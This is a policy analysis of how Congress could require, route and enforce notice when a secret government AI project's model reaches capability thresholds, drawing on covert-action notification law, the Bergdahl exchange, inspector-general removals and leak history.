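A fixed number of days doesn't settle the constitutional question either. A defense act for fiscal year 2020 required the government to give Congress 120 days' notice before formally telling other countries that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, which allows surveillance flights. The Trump administration did not wait that long, and the Justice Department called the requirement unconstitutional, as the Congressional Research Service's *OLC* explains. But the fixed period made the breach obvious, and members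 of Congress objected.

The constitutional argument would be weaker against a deadline for the example project. Cooper's opinion concerns diplomacy and secret operations abroad, and it accepts that Congress has broad power to investigate the departments it regulates and funds. Training a model in an American laboratory involves no negotiation with a foreign government. If the National Security Agency used the March checkpoint to break into a foreign ministry, the president would have a better case for delay. Congress could protect the deadline for test results by putting it in a separate provision from any rule on operations abroad.

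### How much a model improves during a delay

Even a deadline set in days can get longer over the years. In 1983, the Nunn–McCurdy Act allowed at most 97 days between the end of the quarter in which a critical breach occurred and the secretary of defense's decision to certify the program. By 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service, the maximum was 195 days, or 225 when the program's cost report followed the president's budget. Measured from when the program's manager first had reason to believe there was a breach, the period could last 255 or 285 days. Some analysts complained that the process often ran across two budget cycles.

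Congress hears about the breach itself much sooner, within 45 days of the end of the quarter. The secretary's judgment on whether the program should continue comes later, and some of the extra time probably allows a better investigation. The delay may be tolerable for a weapon, whose design usually changes little in six months, but an AI model can change a great deal in that time.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI models can complete at roughly four months, down from seven. If progress continues at a steady rate, the time horizon grows during a delay by this factor:

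growth = 2^(delay / doubling time)

If the time horizon of the newest models doubles every four months (about 122 days), it grows by a factor of 2^(45/122), or about 1.3, during a 45-day delay. Suppose a test shows that a model has a time horizon of eight hours. By the time the committee hears of it 45 days later, the newest model could have a time horizon of about ten hours. After 195 days, it could be 24 hours, or three working days.

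The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Anthropic gives horizons of about four minutes for its best model in March 2024, 90 minutes a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. These figures imply that the horizon doubled every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second.

| Delay | Growth if horizons double every 2.7 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
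| 7 days | 1.06 times | 1.04 times | 1.02 times |
| 45 days | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 97 days | 2.3 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 195 days | 5.2 times | 3.0 times | 1.9 times |

The current rate is hard to know, because METR's tasks no longer measure the best models reliably and its estimates depend heavily on how it scores cheating. Anthropic concedes that the trend could flatten, though it thinks this unlikely. The trend also describes the best models from several companies, while a single government project might make no progress for months and then improve suddenly. Time horizons measure mostly software work, so they may be a poor guide to how fast a model's hacking improves.

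Even so, every column supports the same deadline. A week's delay makes little difference at any of these rates, but after a delay of 195 days, legislators would receive a description of a model that the project has probably replaced. They would lose almost nothing if the project spent a few days checking a result, but during the six-week wait for the review board, horizons would grow by about 27% at the four-month rate.

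### Accuracy and forecasts

Short deadlines sometimes produce mistakes, but a mistaken notice can still be useful. In its report for September 2010, the Pentagon told Congress that a program to destroy chemical weapons had a significant cost breach. The report prompted Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, to order a closer examination, which found that the breach was critical rather than significant. The Pentagon corrected the record in its December report. If it had waited until it was certain of the category, Congress would have heard nothing in the meantime.

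A committee could start ignoring notices if many are retracted, so the deadline should leave some time for checking. For a test result, about seven days would usually be enough, counted from when the agency has reasonable cause to believe the program has reached a milestone.

Congress could also require notice before a model crosses a threshold. The EU does this for training compute, which developers plan in advance. The Pentagon objects to early warnings about costs because managers may still be able to prevent the breach. That objection is weak here, because if the director responded to a warning by training a smaller model, legislators would merely have received one unnecessary notice.

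Test scores are much harder to forecast. If the example project's model had an eight-hour horizon on March 2 and the trigger were 16 hours, it would reach the trigger in late May if its horizon doubled every 2.7 months, in early July if it doubled every four months, and in early October if it doubled every seven. A director could choose the slowest estimate and honestly say that no crossing was near. A duty to report forecasts might also encourage the project to stop making them.

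A lower threshold would give similar warning without relying on a prediction. Congress could require a first notice at eight hours and a second at 16. At the four-month doubling rate, the first notice would come about four months before the model reaches 16 hours, enough time for a committee to hold a hearing. The second would still be necessary because the model might reach 16 hours much sooner than expected.

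## Who receives the notice

Early notice gives a committee time to hold a hearing, but only if the notice goes to legislators who can understand it and act on it. Congress could choose any of several groups:

| Recipients | Number | Relevant expertise | Party balance | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Congress | 535 voting members | Varies widely | Follows the election result | Change the law or cut off money |
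| Full committees | Dozens | Members and staff who know the subject | Majority party usually has more seats | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas and amend bills |
| Chairs and ranking members of one committee in each chamber | 4 | The same staff, if they may consult them | Equal | Question officials, and the chairs can call hearings |
| Party leaders | 4 | Few specialists of their own | Equal | Influence which bills reach a vote |
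| Gang of Eight | 8 | Intelligence, but not necessarily AI | Equal | Press the president and influence funding |

Small groups are better balanced between the parties, but they have less power because Congress acts by voting. Four leaders who oppose a program still have to persuade colleagues to stop it, and secrecy may prevent them from explaining their objections.

### The Gang of Eight rule

In 1980, President Carter tried to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling the intelligence committees beforehand. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents tell a smaller group "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. Congress created the Gang of Eight rule later that year.

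The rule is now in section 3093 of the U.S. Code. If the president finds that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make it "essential" to limit access, the president may report a covert action to eight members of Congress instead of the full intelligence committees. The eight are the four party leaders and the chair and ranking member of each committee. The president may add other congressional leaders.

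The statute doesn't define extraordinary circumstances, and Cumming concluded that the decision appears to be the president's alone. The law's negotiators wrote in 1991 that they meant covert actions so sensitive or dangerous that as few people as possible should know of them. They also expected the executive to restrict knowledge just as tightly among its own officials. That expectation would be a useful test for an AI program. If several hundred contractors knew about the example project's March result, the director would have a weak case for withholding it from a few dozen legislators.

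In 2009, the House Intelligence Committee tried to let the committees, rather than the president, decide when to limit a briefing. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration threatened a veto, and in 2010 Congress passed a milder Senate version. The president must now give written reasons for the restriction to the eight members who receive the notice. Within 180 days, the president must either open the finding to all members of the intelligence committees or send those eight members new reasons for keeping it closed. In the meantime, the president must tell every committee member that a restricted notice exists and provide a "general description" of it.

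These changes make it harder to hide a covert action from a committee for years. But the president can renew the restriction every 180 days without limit, and can omit details from the description when the reasons for secrecy require it.

As the Congressional Research Service reads the law, a president who gives no advance notice of a covert action, even to the eight congressional leaders, must later inform both full intelligence committees. An AI statute could create a similar incentive to give notice on time by requiring a director who missed the deadline to send the full details to every member of the committees.

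The Gang of Eight rule covers only covert actions, so it wouldn't apply to the March result. Officials also use an informal version known as the Gang of Four for other sensitive intelligence work. They brief the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees orally, and the Congressional Research Service notes that nobody keeps a written record. Neither the law nor the committees' rules provide for these briefings, but committee leaders have generally accepted them. Officials might offer the same arrangement for a secret AI result, so a statute should state that briefing the leaders does not satisfy a duty to notify the committees.

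### Senator Rockefeller's letter

On July 17, 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a classified briefing on the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance. He wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand the same day, according to Media Matters (2006). In the passage reproduced in emptywheel's *Jay Rockefeller's Surveillance Machines* (2010), he wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". Because of the security restrictions and his "inability to consult staff or counsel on my own", he felt unable to "fully evaluate much less endorse" the program.

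Rockefeller also told Cheney the program sounded like data mining that the Senate was moving to defund. He had noticed a possible conflict with Congress's wishes but had nobody to help him check whether it was real.

Other recipients later complained about what officials had left out. CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan* reports that former Senator Bob Graham remembered a briefing on changes in international surveillance that seemed "fairly mechanical", but did not remember hearing about eavesdropping on people inside the United States. Senator Harry Reid said officials had withheld important details from his only briefing. Both spoke after the program became a scandal, when they had reason to distance themselves from it. But a lawyer or engineer at the briefings might have asked whose calls the agency was collecting.

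Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chair, rejected Rockefeller's account. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying* that he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years. In the Lawrence Journal-World's *Cheney seeks expanded presidential powers*, he argued that Rockefeller could have requested committee action or new legislation, and accused him of "feigning helplessness."

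Roberts had a point, because the law gave Rockefeller more freedom than he seems to have used. The Congressional Research Service found no statute that stops committee leaders from sharing a restricted briefing with their members. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* describes the supposed ban as more a convention than a binding rule. But some members who attended the briefings said the executive branch had forbidden them to tell colleagues. If Rockefeller had obeyed, he could not have explained to the committee why it should act.

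Both committees had rules giving every member access to papers the committee received. Officials can avoid those rules by briefing orally, which leaves no papers to ask for.

A restricted briefing can still have some effect. Representative Pete Hoekstra said he once complained to President Bush and got a policy changed, though belonging to the president's party may have helped. But Silvestre Reyes, a Democrat who chaired the House committee, said that under Bush he could not bring lawyers or subject experts to restricted briefings, and that the committee was "at a huge disadvantage", according to the Congressional Research Service.

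A legislator who had to review the March result alone would face the same problem Rockefeller did. An engineer would ask how closely the test network resembled a real one, how many attempts the checkpoint needed and whether staff had given it hints. Without those answers, the legislator could not tell whether the director was right to call the test easy.

### Britain and Germany

The United Kingdom's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members drawn from both Houses of Parliament, none of them ministers. According to vLex's copy of the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each House appoints its own members to the committee. The committee's members choose their chair.

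The 2013 act gave the committee power to require information from the intelligence agencies and to examine past operations of significant national interest. A minister can veto a request, according to a report hosted by GUARDINT, a research project on intelligence oversight. Civil society groups quoted in the GUARDINT collection object that the committee cannot consider matters the prime minister regards as part of an ongoing operation, and that ministers can withhold "sensitive" information, such as details of sources and methods.

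Germany's Parliamentary Oversight Panel Act requires the government to inform the panel comprehensively, without waiting to be asked, about the federal intelligence services' general activities and about "Vorgänge von besonderer Bedeutung" (events of special importance). The duty to report on general activities is ongoing, and the events that trigger a further report are broadly defined.

Suppose each country's signals intelligence agency trained the example project's model. The British committee could demand the March test results, but it would first have to know they existed. The prime minister might also call the model part of an ongoing operation, which could keep information about the model from the committee until training ended. The committee could reply that training a model involves spending and policy, which it has examined since 1994.

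The German panel should hear about the project without asking, because training a frontier model would be part of the agency's general activity. The hacking result would probably count as an event of special importance, but the government would be the first to judge whether it does.

If a science ministry trained the same model, neither body would clearly be entitled to hear about it. The German duty covers the intelligence services, and the British committee oversees the intelligence agencies and related government work. Each country would need to name another recipient or extend its existing committee's remit to cover state AI programs in any part of government.

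### Committees for the example project

In the United States, the example project could interest at least four pairs of committees. The House Science Committee and the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee oversee the Energy Department's research. The Armed Services committees would claim jurisdiction if the nuclear security agency ran the project. The Appropriations committees would fund it in either case, and the Intelligence committees would want to know if the National Security Agency borrowed a checkpoint.

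A statute that required notice only to "the appropriate committees" would let the director choose among them. The director might pick the one with the friendliest chair or the staff with the least technical expertise. Members of the other committees might not know about the notice, or might assume that colleagues were handling it. Congress could avoid this by naming each committee and making one in each chamber responsible for following up.

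Naming all eight committees would recreate the kind of long recipient list that Congress shortened for covert operations in 1980. An official who has to brief each committee separately may spend weeks repeating the same briefing. One joint briefing would save time and make it harder to give each committee a different account.

The Gang of Eight would be a poor substitute because none of its members is required to sit on an energy or appropriations committee. The CIA usually pays the initial costs of covert actions from a reserve that Congress refills each year, so the Gang's members have some influence over that money because they can urge colleagues not to refill it. The example project would depend on the Energy Department's budget, so the appropriators would have more direct control.

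### When one party holds both branches

Before the November 2026 election, Republicans held the presidency, the Senate by 53 to 47 and the House by 218 to 212, according to Financial Express' *US Midterms 2026* (2026). So they chaired the committees in both chambers. If a statute had required notice only to chairs, and the hacking result had come in March 2026, only members of the president's party would have received the notice. Some might have asked hard questions, but they would have had less to gain than Democrats from embarrassing the administration.

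Democrats won both chambers on November 3. CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates as Democrats prepare to take Congress* (2026) projected that they would hold at least 54 Senate seats and 251 to 268 House seats, with two Senate races still toss-ups. When the new Congress convenes in January 2027, Democrats will chair the committees, and Hakeem Jeffries is in line to become Speaker, according to Scripps News' *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*. President Trump will keep his veto.

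After the change, a rule that named only chairs would exclude Republicans instead, so both parties have a reason to guarantee notice to ranking members too. The Gang of Eight will still have four members from each party, but its Democrats will now lead the majority.

A ranking member usually can't call a hearing or issue a subpoena alone, but may gain those powers by becoming chair after an election. A Democratic ranking member who had received the March 2026 notice could hold a closed hearing on it as chair in 2027. If only the Republican chair had received it, the new chair might not know the project existed.

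A notice might also arrive when a committee has no members. The House appoints its committees again every two years, at the start of a new Congress in early January, and this can take weeks. Germany avoids a similar gap by keeping its oversight panel at work after an election until the new parliament has chosen a replacement. An American statute could require notices to go to the party leaders during this period, and require the leaders to forward them once the committees have members.

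### Telling many members a little and a few members more

All members of the named committees could receive a one-page notice that a model had met a trigger. Only the chairs and ranking members would also receive the test results, the design of the test network and any other details that might help an attacker. This would limit access to the most sensitive information while still informing the whole committee of the event.

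Section 3093 already requires a similar general description for members outside the Gang of Eight. An AI statute could require the one-page notice to state the date, the listed ability, and whether anyone outside the testing team was using the checkpoint.

Members who receive the details would need technical staff with them who hold security clearances, including at least one person chosen by each party. The staff should be able to take notes, keep the documents in a secure room and question the engineers who ran the test. If a committee had nobody qualified, it could borrow an expert from the Government Accountability Office. Clearances can take months, so the committees would have to choose these people before the first notice arrived.

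Any restriction on the details should expire much sooner than the 180 days allowed for covert actions. If a committee's leaders received the March result on March 16, the other members might have to wait until September 12, and the project would probably have replaced the checkpoint by then. A statute could open the details to the full committee after 30 days unless both the chair and the ranking member agreed to extend the restriction. This would give the decision to Congress, as the House committee tried to do in 2009, and the president would probably raise the same objection.

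A one-page notice might alarm members who could not see the evidence behind it. The technical staff could answer some of their questions in a closed session, and members who were still worried could ask the chair and ranking member to release more of the evidence.

Most legislators would not sit on any of the named committees. Congress could publish the government-wide total of notices once a year, without naming any agency or project. A member who saw the total rise from two to nine could press the committee leaders for an explanation.

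## Enforcing a duty to notify

Congress can't punish an agency for hiding an event that Congress doesn't know about. If the example project's director tells no one about the March hacking result, the committees see what they would have seen if the checkpoint had failed the test. Enforcement therefore requires a way to discover missing notices as well as a penalty for them.

Two well-documented violations, a prisoner exchange in 2014 and the removal of inspectors general in 2025, are good evidence of how the penalties work. Because both happened in public, they provide little evidence about how to catch a secret violation.

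### Finding a missed notice

Even an agency that does little secret work can take years to report that it failed to notify legislators. The Labor Department spent $498,095 in September 2017 without giving Congress the advance notice that a spending law required. It reported the violation in October 2024, according to GAO's *Antideficiency Act Reports*.

Officials and legislators may also disagree about whether notice was given. The Daily Beast's *Hegseth Humiliated as Senators Threaten to Clip His Wings* reports that a defense official told a Senate hearing that lawmakers had been briefed on plans to cut the number of American troops in Romania. Roger Wicker, the Republican chair, asked where he had got that information, and Senator Rick Scott asked for the dates, "because I wasn't invited". A statute could prevent such disputes by requiring written notice that counts as given only when a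 committee clerk records its arrival.

Congress could also require a report every quarter, even when no events have occurred. The director would list the notices sent and state that no other listed event had occurred. To hide the March result, the director would have to make a false statement instead of staying silent. If the report didn't arrive, the committees would know something was wrong, though not what it was.

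An inspector with direct access to the test logs could check the director's statement. But inspectors work inside the executive branch, and the president can remove them. In 2025 the acting inspector general of the Education Department told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation. The president later replaced him (Government Executive, *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides*, 2025). The replacement was legal, and the article doesn't establish that the complaint caused it.

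### The Bergdahl exchange

On May 31, 2014, the Pentagon sent five Guantanamo detainees to Qatar in return for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier held by the Taliban. That year's defense act required the secretary of defense to notify eight committees at least 30 days before such a transfer. The secretary's letters were dated the day of the transfer, and committee staff said the letters arrived two days later.

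Nine Republican senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the transfer without notice was legal. GAO's *Department of Defense—Compliance with Statutory Notification Requirement* (2014) found that the Pentagon had broken two laws. Section 8111 of the defense spending act barred the use of the act's funds for a transfer "except in accordance with" the notice law. The Antideficiency Act forbids agencies to spend more than Congress has made available. Because section 8111 made no money available for a transfer without notice, all $988,400 that the Pentagon committed to the transfer exceeded the amount available.

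The Pentagon replied that the transfer was lawful because the secretary had made the required findings about security, and nothing in the notice law made a transfer unlawful if the notice was missing. GAO answered that section 8111 of the spending act gave every part of the notice law equal weight, and that the Pentagon's reading would make the notice requirement meaningless. GAO's argument depended on the spending act, so the Pentagon's reading would have been harder to refute if Congress had passed only the notice law. An AI statute should therefore require notice and also state that acting without it is unlawful.

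The executive branch faced few consequences for the violation. GAO told the Pentagon to report it to the president and Congress, but had no power to undo the exchange or punish anyone. Officials who break the Antideficiency Act can be disciplined, and those who do so knowingly and willfully can be fined or imprisoned. But the Justice Department would have to bring the criminal case, and it agreed with the Pentagon that the exchange was lawful, according to a Pentagon spokesman in The Spokesman-Review's *GAO lawyer*.

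### The inspectors general

Congress strengthened the notice rule in 2022, after President Trump removed several inspectors general in his first term and cited little more than a loss of confidence. The president had to give Congress 30 days' notice and a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", Law & Crime reports. In January 2025, on the fifth day of his second term, Trump removed 17 inspectors general without giving either. The White House notified them in a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their agencies cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

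The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee asked the president for the missing notice. Eight of the inspectors later sued, and CBS News reports that the judge found no sign of a reply to the senators. The government argued that the law did not require the president to wait 30 days after notifying Congress, according to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al* (2025).

In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" the president had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors. She found that they had not shown irreparable harm, because the president could send Congress the notice and remove them again 30 days later. She called the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach". She put off deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court ruled in a related case about the president's power to remove officials. By July 2026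 that case was no longer delaying the lawsuit, and she set dates for the next steps. The docket listed no appeal at that point.

The president got the vacancies he wanted, and the Senate began confirming his nominees while the case was pending. The government may owe the inspectors back pay, but the amount might be small if the court counts only the 30 days they should have had.

Courts gave stronger remedies in two other removal cases. In November 2026, a federal appeals court upheld an order that bars the administration from removing the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, without a board's approval, according to RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit in Voice of America* (2026). A judge also retroactively reinstated a federal prosecutor, Maurene Comey, with back pay because the Justice Department had ignored her legal protections as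 an employee, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*. The inspectors had relied on a notice that the president owed to Congress. The court order had a practical effect in the Voice of America case because the president could not have removed the director just by waiting 30 days.

The example project would have the same problem. If a court found that the director had illegally failed to report the March result, it could order the director to send the notice, but by then the staff might have been using the checkpoint for a year.

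### Money and authority that depend on notice

Congress can make notice a condition of spending, as it did in the Bergdahl case. *Public Law 96-450* (1980) barred intelligence agencies from spending more on a program than Congress had authorized unless they gave 15 days' notice. A broader rule, now in Section 3094 of Title 50, lets intelligence agencies spend appropriated money only on activities that Congress specifically authorized, with exceptions that mostly require notice. For example, an agency can move money from one authorized activity to another only if the new activity has a higher priority and a senior official notifies the intelligence and appropriations committees. Separately, nobody can spend money on a covert action until the president has approved it in a finding.

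The simplest version is Section 3348a of the U.S. Code, *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, which bars all spending on a program until the head of the responsible office has briefed the four party leaders.

These bars work partly through the federal employees who certify payments. An employee who certifies a payment that the law prohibits can be personally liable, and so has a reason to ask whether the notice went out. In a secret project, however, the employee may see only an electricity bill and not know that a model checkpoint has passed a capability test.

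Suppose Congress banned all spending on the example project from the day a notice was overdue. If the notice was due on March 16 and the project cost $2 million a day, the illegal spending would reach $360 million by September 12. That would be a far larger violation than the Bergdahl exchange, but it would affect the director only if someone discovered the violation. The ban would also stop payments to the guards and engineers who keep the model secure. A better ban would stop further training and any use outside the testing team but allow spending on security.

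Authority that lapses on a fixed date avoids part of the detection problem. Congress could let the project train models for only 90 days after each quarterly report. If the next report didn't arrive, the authority would end without legislators having to know of any hidden event or pass a new law. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 similarly gives the president 60 days to end American involvement in hostilities unless Congress approves it. The 60 days start when the president reports to Congress or when the report was due, whichever is earlier, so a president gains no time under the law by not reporting.

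The resolution also shows how officials can avoid a lapse. In 2011, the Obama administration continued air operations over Libya beyond 60 days by arguing that they did not amount to "hostilities". The director of the example project might similarly claim that running more data through a checkpoint was maintenance rather than training. That argument would be harder to make if the lapse were based on spending or computer use.

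### Withheld travel money

Congress has recently tried withholding part of an official's office budget to get information. In late 2025, it wanted unedited video of American strikes on boats that the military said were carrying drugs. Bloomberg Government's *Defense Bill Mandates Hegseth Briefings on Drug-Boat Strikes* (2025) describes a provision in the 2026 defense bill that withheld 25% of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until he supplied the video. A summary by the House Armed Services Committee Democrats (2025) adds that the bill tied the secretary's funds to copies of all execute orders, which direct military operations.

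A limit of this kind became law, but the Senate Armed Services Committee was still asking for the video in June 2026. Its new bill would withhold 75% of the travel budget. The committee also wanted investigations of civilian deaths in Yemen and Iran, an overdue report on Ukraine, and information on how the Pentagon notifies Congress about sensitive military operations, according to Military Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026). Politico saw the larger cut as a sign that the first one had not worked, according to Mediaite's *Senators Threaten to Freeze Pete Hegseth's Travel Budget Over School Bombing Documents*.

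The first cut may have failed because it was too small to notice. An official can spend the first 75% of a budget normally, so a 25% cut has no effect until late in the year. Copp and Robertson report in *Senate targets Hegseth's travel in standoff over apparent Iran school attack* that it was unclear how close Hegseth had come to the limit. A 75% cut would take effect much sooner.

Travel limits have the advantage of affecting the person who decides whether to comply while doing little harm to the work itself. The Republican-led committee approved its 2027 bill by 18 votes to 9, so members of a president's own party may accept a penalty this mild. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds that the Senate bill also uses travel limits for ordinary matters, such as a report on software purchasing.

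However, Congress can't simply stop a named official's pay. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a spending provision that denied salaries to three government employees whom legislators considered subversive, because it punished them without a trial. A travel limit is legally safer if it applies to an office, whoever holds it, and ends when the report arrives.

All these penalties require a law. The president can veto a new law, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto. Legislators would do better to put the penalties in the original AI statute than to try to pass them after a violation.

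### Certificates and disclosure by staff

The law could require the director to sign the quarterly report personally. Senior officials often rely on summaries from their staff, and having to sign would give the director a reason to ask whether anything is missing. Lying in a document that a statute requires an agency to send to Congress is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and might not pursue an official who had followed the president's wishes. But prosecutors normally have five years to bring charges, so a different administration in 2029 could charge a director who signed a false report in 2027, unless the president had already pardoned the director.

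A careful director might also sign a certificate that was technically true, for example by writing that no listed event had occurred "to my knowledge" without asking the laboratory heads. Congress could require the director to certify having asked them and to attach their signed answers.

Engineers can tell Congress what the director leaves out, if the law protects them. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees and contractors of intelligence agencies report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. Willfully withholding an important fact about an intelligence activity from Congress counts as an urgent concern. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.

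In 2019, Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, blocked this route. An intelligence officer filed a complaint on August 12 about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general found it credible and urgent. Maguire withheld it from the committees after Justice Department lawyers concluded that it did not concern an intelligence activity under his authority. The inspector general told the committees on September 9 that a complaint existed, without describing it. They received it on September 25, 44 days after the officer filed it, though the law allows 21.

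The engineer on the example project would be in a weaker position, since training a model may not count as an intelligence activity. An AI statute could let any employee or contractor report a missing notice to an inspector, and require the inspector to send the report directly to the committees. The statute should also protect the person's security clearance, because an agency could end an engineer's career by withdrawing it.

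### Subpoenas, contempt and lawsuits

A congressional committee that suspects the government failed to send a required notice can subpoena documents and witnesses. If an official refuses to comply, the chamber can hold them in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which may decline to prosecute. In 2012, the House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt over documents about a failed gun-trafficking investigation, and his department declined to prosecute him. Each chamber can also detain people itself, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

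A committee can ask a court to enforce the subpoena instead, but this is slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019. He testified in June 2021 under a negotiated agreement, after a new president had taken office. If AI time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow about eightyfold between the subpoena and the testimony.

Legislators who sue over a missing notice must first show standing, meaning that the violation injured them in a way a court can remedy. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by six members of Congress who claimed that a law had reduced the power of their votes. The Court considered this a loss to Congress as an institution and noted that neither chamber had authorized the suit. In the inspectors' case, 29 Democratic senators filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs instead of filing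 their own suit.

Outsiders also have trouble enforcing the duty in court. GAO mentions that a judge dismissed a Guantanamo detainee's challenge to the constitutionality of the notice law for lack of standing. Outsiders are also unlikely to know enough about a secret AI project to sue.

A statute might improve legislators' chances in court by giving named members a personal right to the notice. In 2020, a federal appeals court let a group of House members sue under a law that entitles any seven members of the House oversight committee to request information from agencies. The court reasoned that the agency had denied them information they were personally entitled to. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but vacated it in 2023 after the members dropped their suit, so it is no longer binding. Congress could also authorize each chamber to sue, though a judge might still refuse to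 settle a dispute between the branches.

### The constitutional objection

Presidents have long claimed that the Constitution gives them control over national security information, and that Congress can't always make them share it. When President Obama signed the defense act that contained the 30-day notice rule, he attached a written comment, called a signing statement. He wrote that the section could violate the separation of powers "in certain circumstances", because the executive needed to be able to act quickly in negotiations with other countries. A signing statement doesn't change the law, but officials may follow it when they decide whether to obey a provision.

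The Pentagon made a similar argument after the exchange, telling GAO that notice would have interfered with the president's duties to protect service members and Americans abroad. It added that Congress could not use its spending power to impose a requirement that it could not constitutionally impose directly. GAO gave no opinion on this, since it presumes that laws are constitutional and leaves the question to the courts.

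Executive branch lawyers often rely on *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a security clearance, and he appealed to a federal personnel board. The Supreme Court held that the board could not review the reasons for the denial. It wrote that the president's authority to control access to national security information comes from the Constitution, mainly from his role as commander in chief, and doesn't depend on a grant from Congress.

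If that authority were exclusive, Congress could never require notice of a classified test result. But *Egan* concerned an employee and a board, and involved no request from a congressional committee. The Court was also interpreting a statute that didn't mention clearances. It wrote that courts are reluctant to intervene in such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which suggests that a clear statute could lead to a different result.

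Supporters of a duty to notify can also point to Congress's own powers. The Constitution lets Congress raise armies and make rules for the armed forces. It also forbids taking money from the Treasury without an appropriation and requires a regular public account of spending. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court held that Congress can compel people to provide information it needs to write laws. Legislators would struggle to decide whether to fund a secret model if they are not allowed to know what it does.

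The Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress can force a president to give classified information to its committees. The president's case for secrecy is weaker for the March result than for an operation abroad such as the Bergdahl exchange, and would depend mostly on the broad reading of *Egan*. The Voice of America ruling also somewhat supports Congress's position. The appeals court upheld the board's role because the president could remove its members and so kept ultimate control. A notice requirement leaves the president with even more control, although that case did not involve secrets.

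An AI statute could reduce the risk of losing in court by expressly covering classified information and naming the committees that receive that information. It could also state that if a court strikes down the duty in one situation, such as a military operation, the duty still applies in all others.

### Ranking the tools

An enforcement tool is more useful if it works without a judge and without help from the officials who broke the law. The table starts with the tools that best meet this test.

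| Tool | Does it work without a court? | Does it work without the executive's cooperation? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected disclosure by staff | Yes | Yes, if staff or an inspector can reach the committees directly | Staff may fear for their clearances and careers |
| Authority or money that lapses without a report | Yes | Partly, because officials must stop when it lapses | Officials can redefine what they are doing |
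| Withheld travel or office budget | Yes | Partly, because budget staff must apply the limit | The amounts may be too small to matter |
| Personal certification | It exposes a missing report, but punishing a false one takes a trial | Partly, because prosecutors must act on a false one | Careful wording and pardons |
| Funding bar tied to a specific event | Yes | No, because only the agency may know that the event occurred | It has no effect while the event stays hidden |
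| Subpoena and contempt | Rarely | Rarely | Delay, and prosecutors who answer to the president |
| Lawsuit | No | Partly, because officials must obey the judgment | Standing, delay and weak remedies |

No penalty in the table can physically stop a determined president. Even after authority to spend has lapsed, someone in the executive branch still has to refuse to pay the bills. But a lapse gives that person a much clearer reason to refuse than a missed notice does. An accountant at the Energy Department can see that the project's authority ended on June 30 and that no new report has arrived, but can't judge whether a checkpoint's hacking ability was reportable.

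A director could keep the project authorized by filing a false report every quarter, and an accountant would have no way to tell. Protected disclosure comes first in the table for this reason. The engineer who ran the March test would know the report was false and, with a secure way to reach an inspector or a committee, could say so before the project spent the next quarter's money.

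## Security and race risks of notice

Anyone who learns of the March result, whether an inspector, a committee lawyer or a legislator, could reveal it. Officials who oppose a duty to notify can therefore argue that it would make AI more dangerous:

1. Telling legislators about a secret result makes a leak more likely.
2. A rival government would learn from the leak that the ability is possible.
3. The rival would speed up its own work.
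4. Both governments would then take less care over safety.

The harm follows only if all four claims hold. Suppose a notice adds a 10% chance of a leak, half of those leaks would give the rival new information, and the rival would speed up in half of those cases. The notice would then have a 2.5% chance of accelerating the race (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025). These numbers are invented, and the evidence for the real ones is poor.

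Two other objections apply even if nothing leaks. Legislators who hear of a new AI capability might demand faster development, and agencies might avoid learning things they would have to report.

### How often legislators leak

In the 1980s, *Congress Is Crippling the CIA* reported that 31 committee members and more than 60 staff heard about proposed covert operations. Representative Michael DeWine complained that any of them could stop an operation by calling a reporter.

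Intelligence officials were less worried. *Sharing Secrets With Lawmakers* (Snider, 1997), a CIA study based on more than 50 interviews, found that the agencies gave Congress "high marks" for protecting intelligence. Apart from a few well-known and rather old cases, none of the agency staff Snider interviewed could name a secret that legislators or their aides had compromised. He did hear of one near miss, in which a member of Congress said after a classified briefing that the public needed to know what she had heard. When the analyst reminded her that it was secret, she replied, "Well, I'm declassifying it," but staff talked her out of it.

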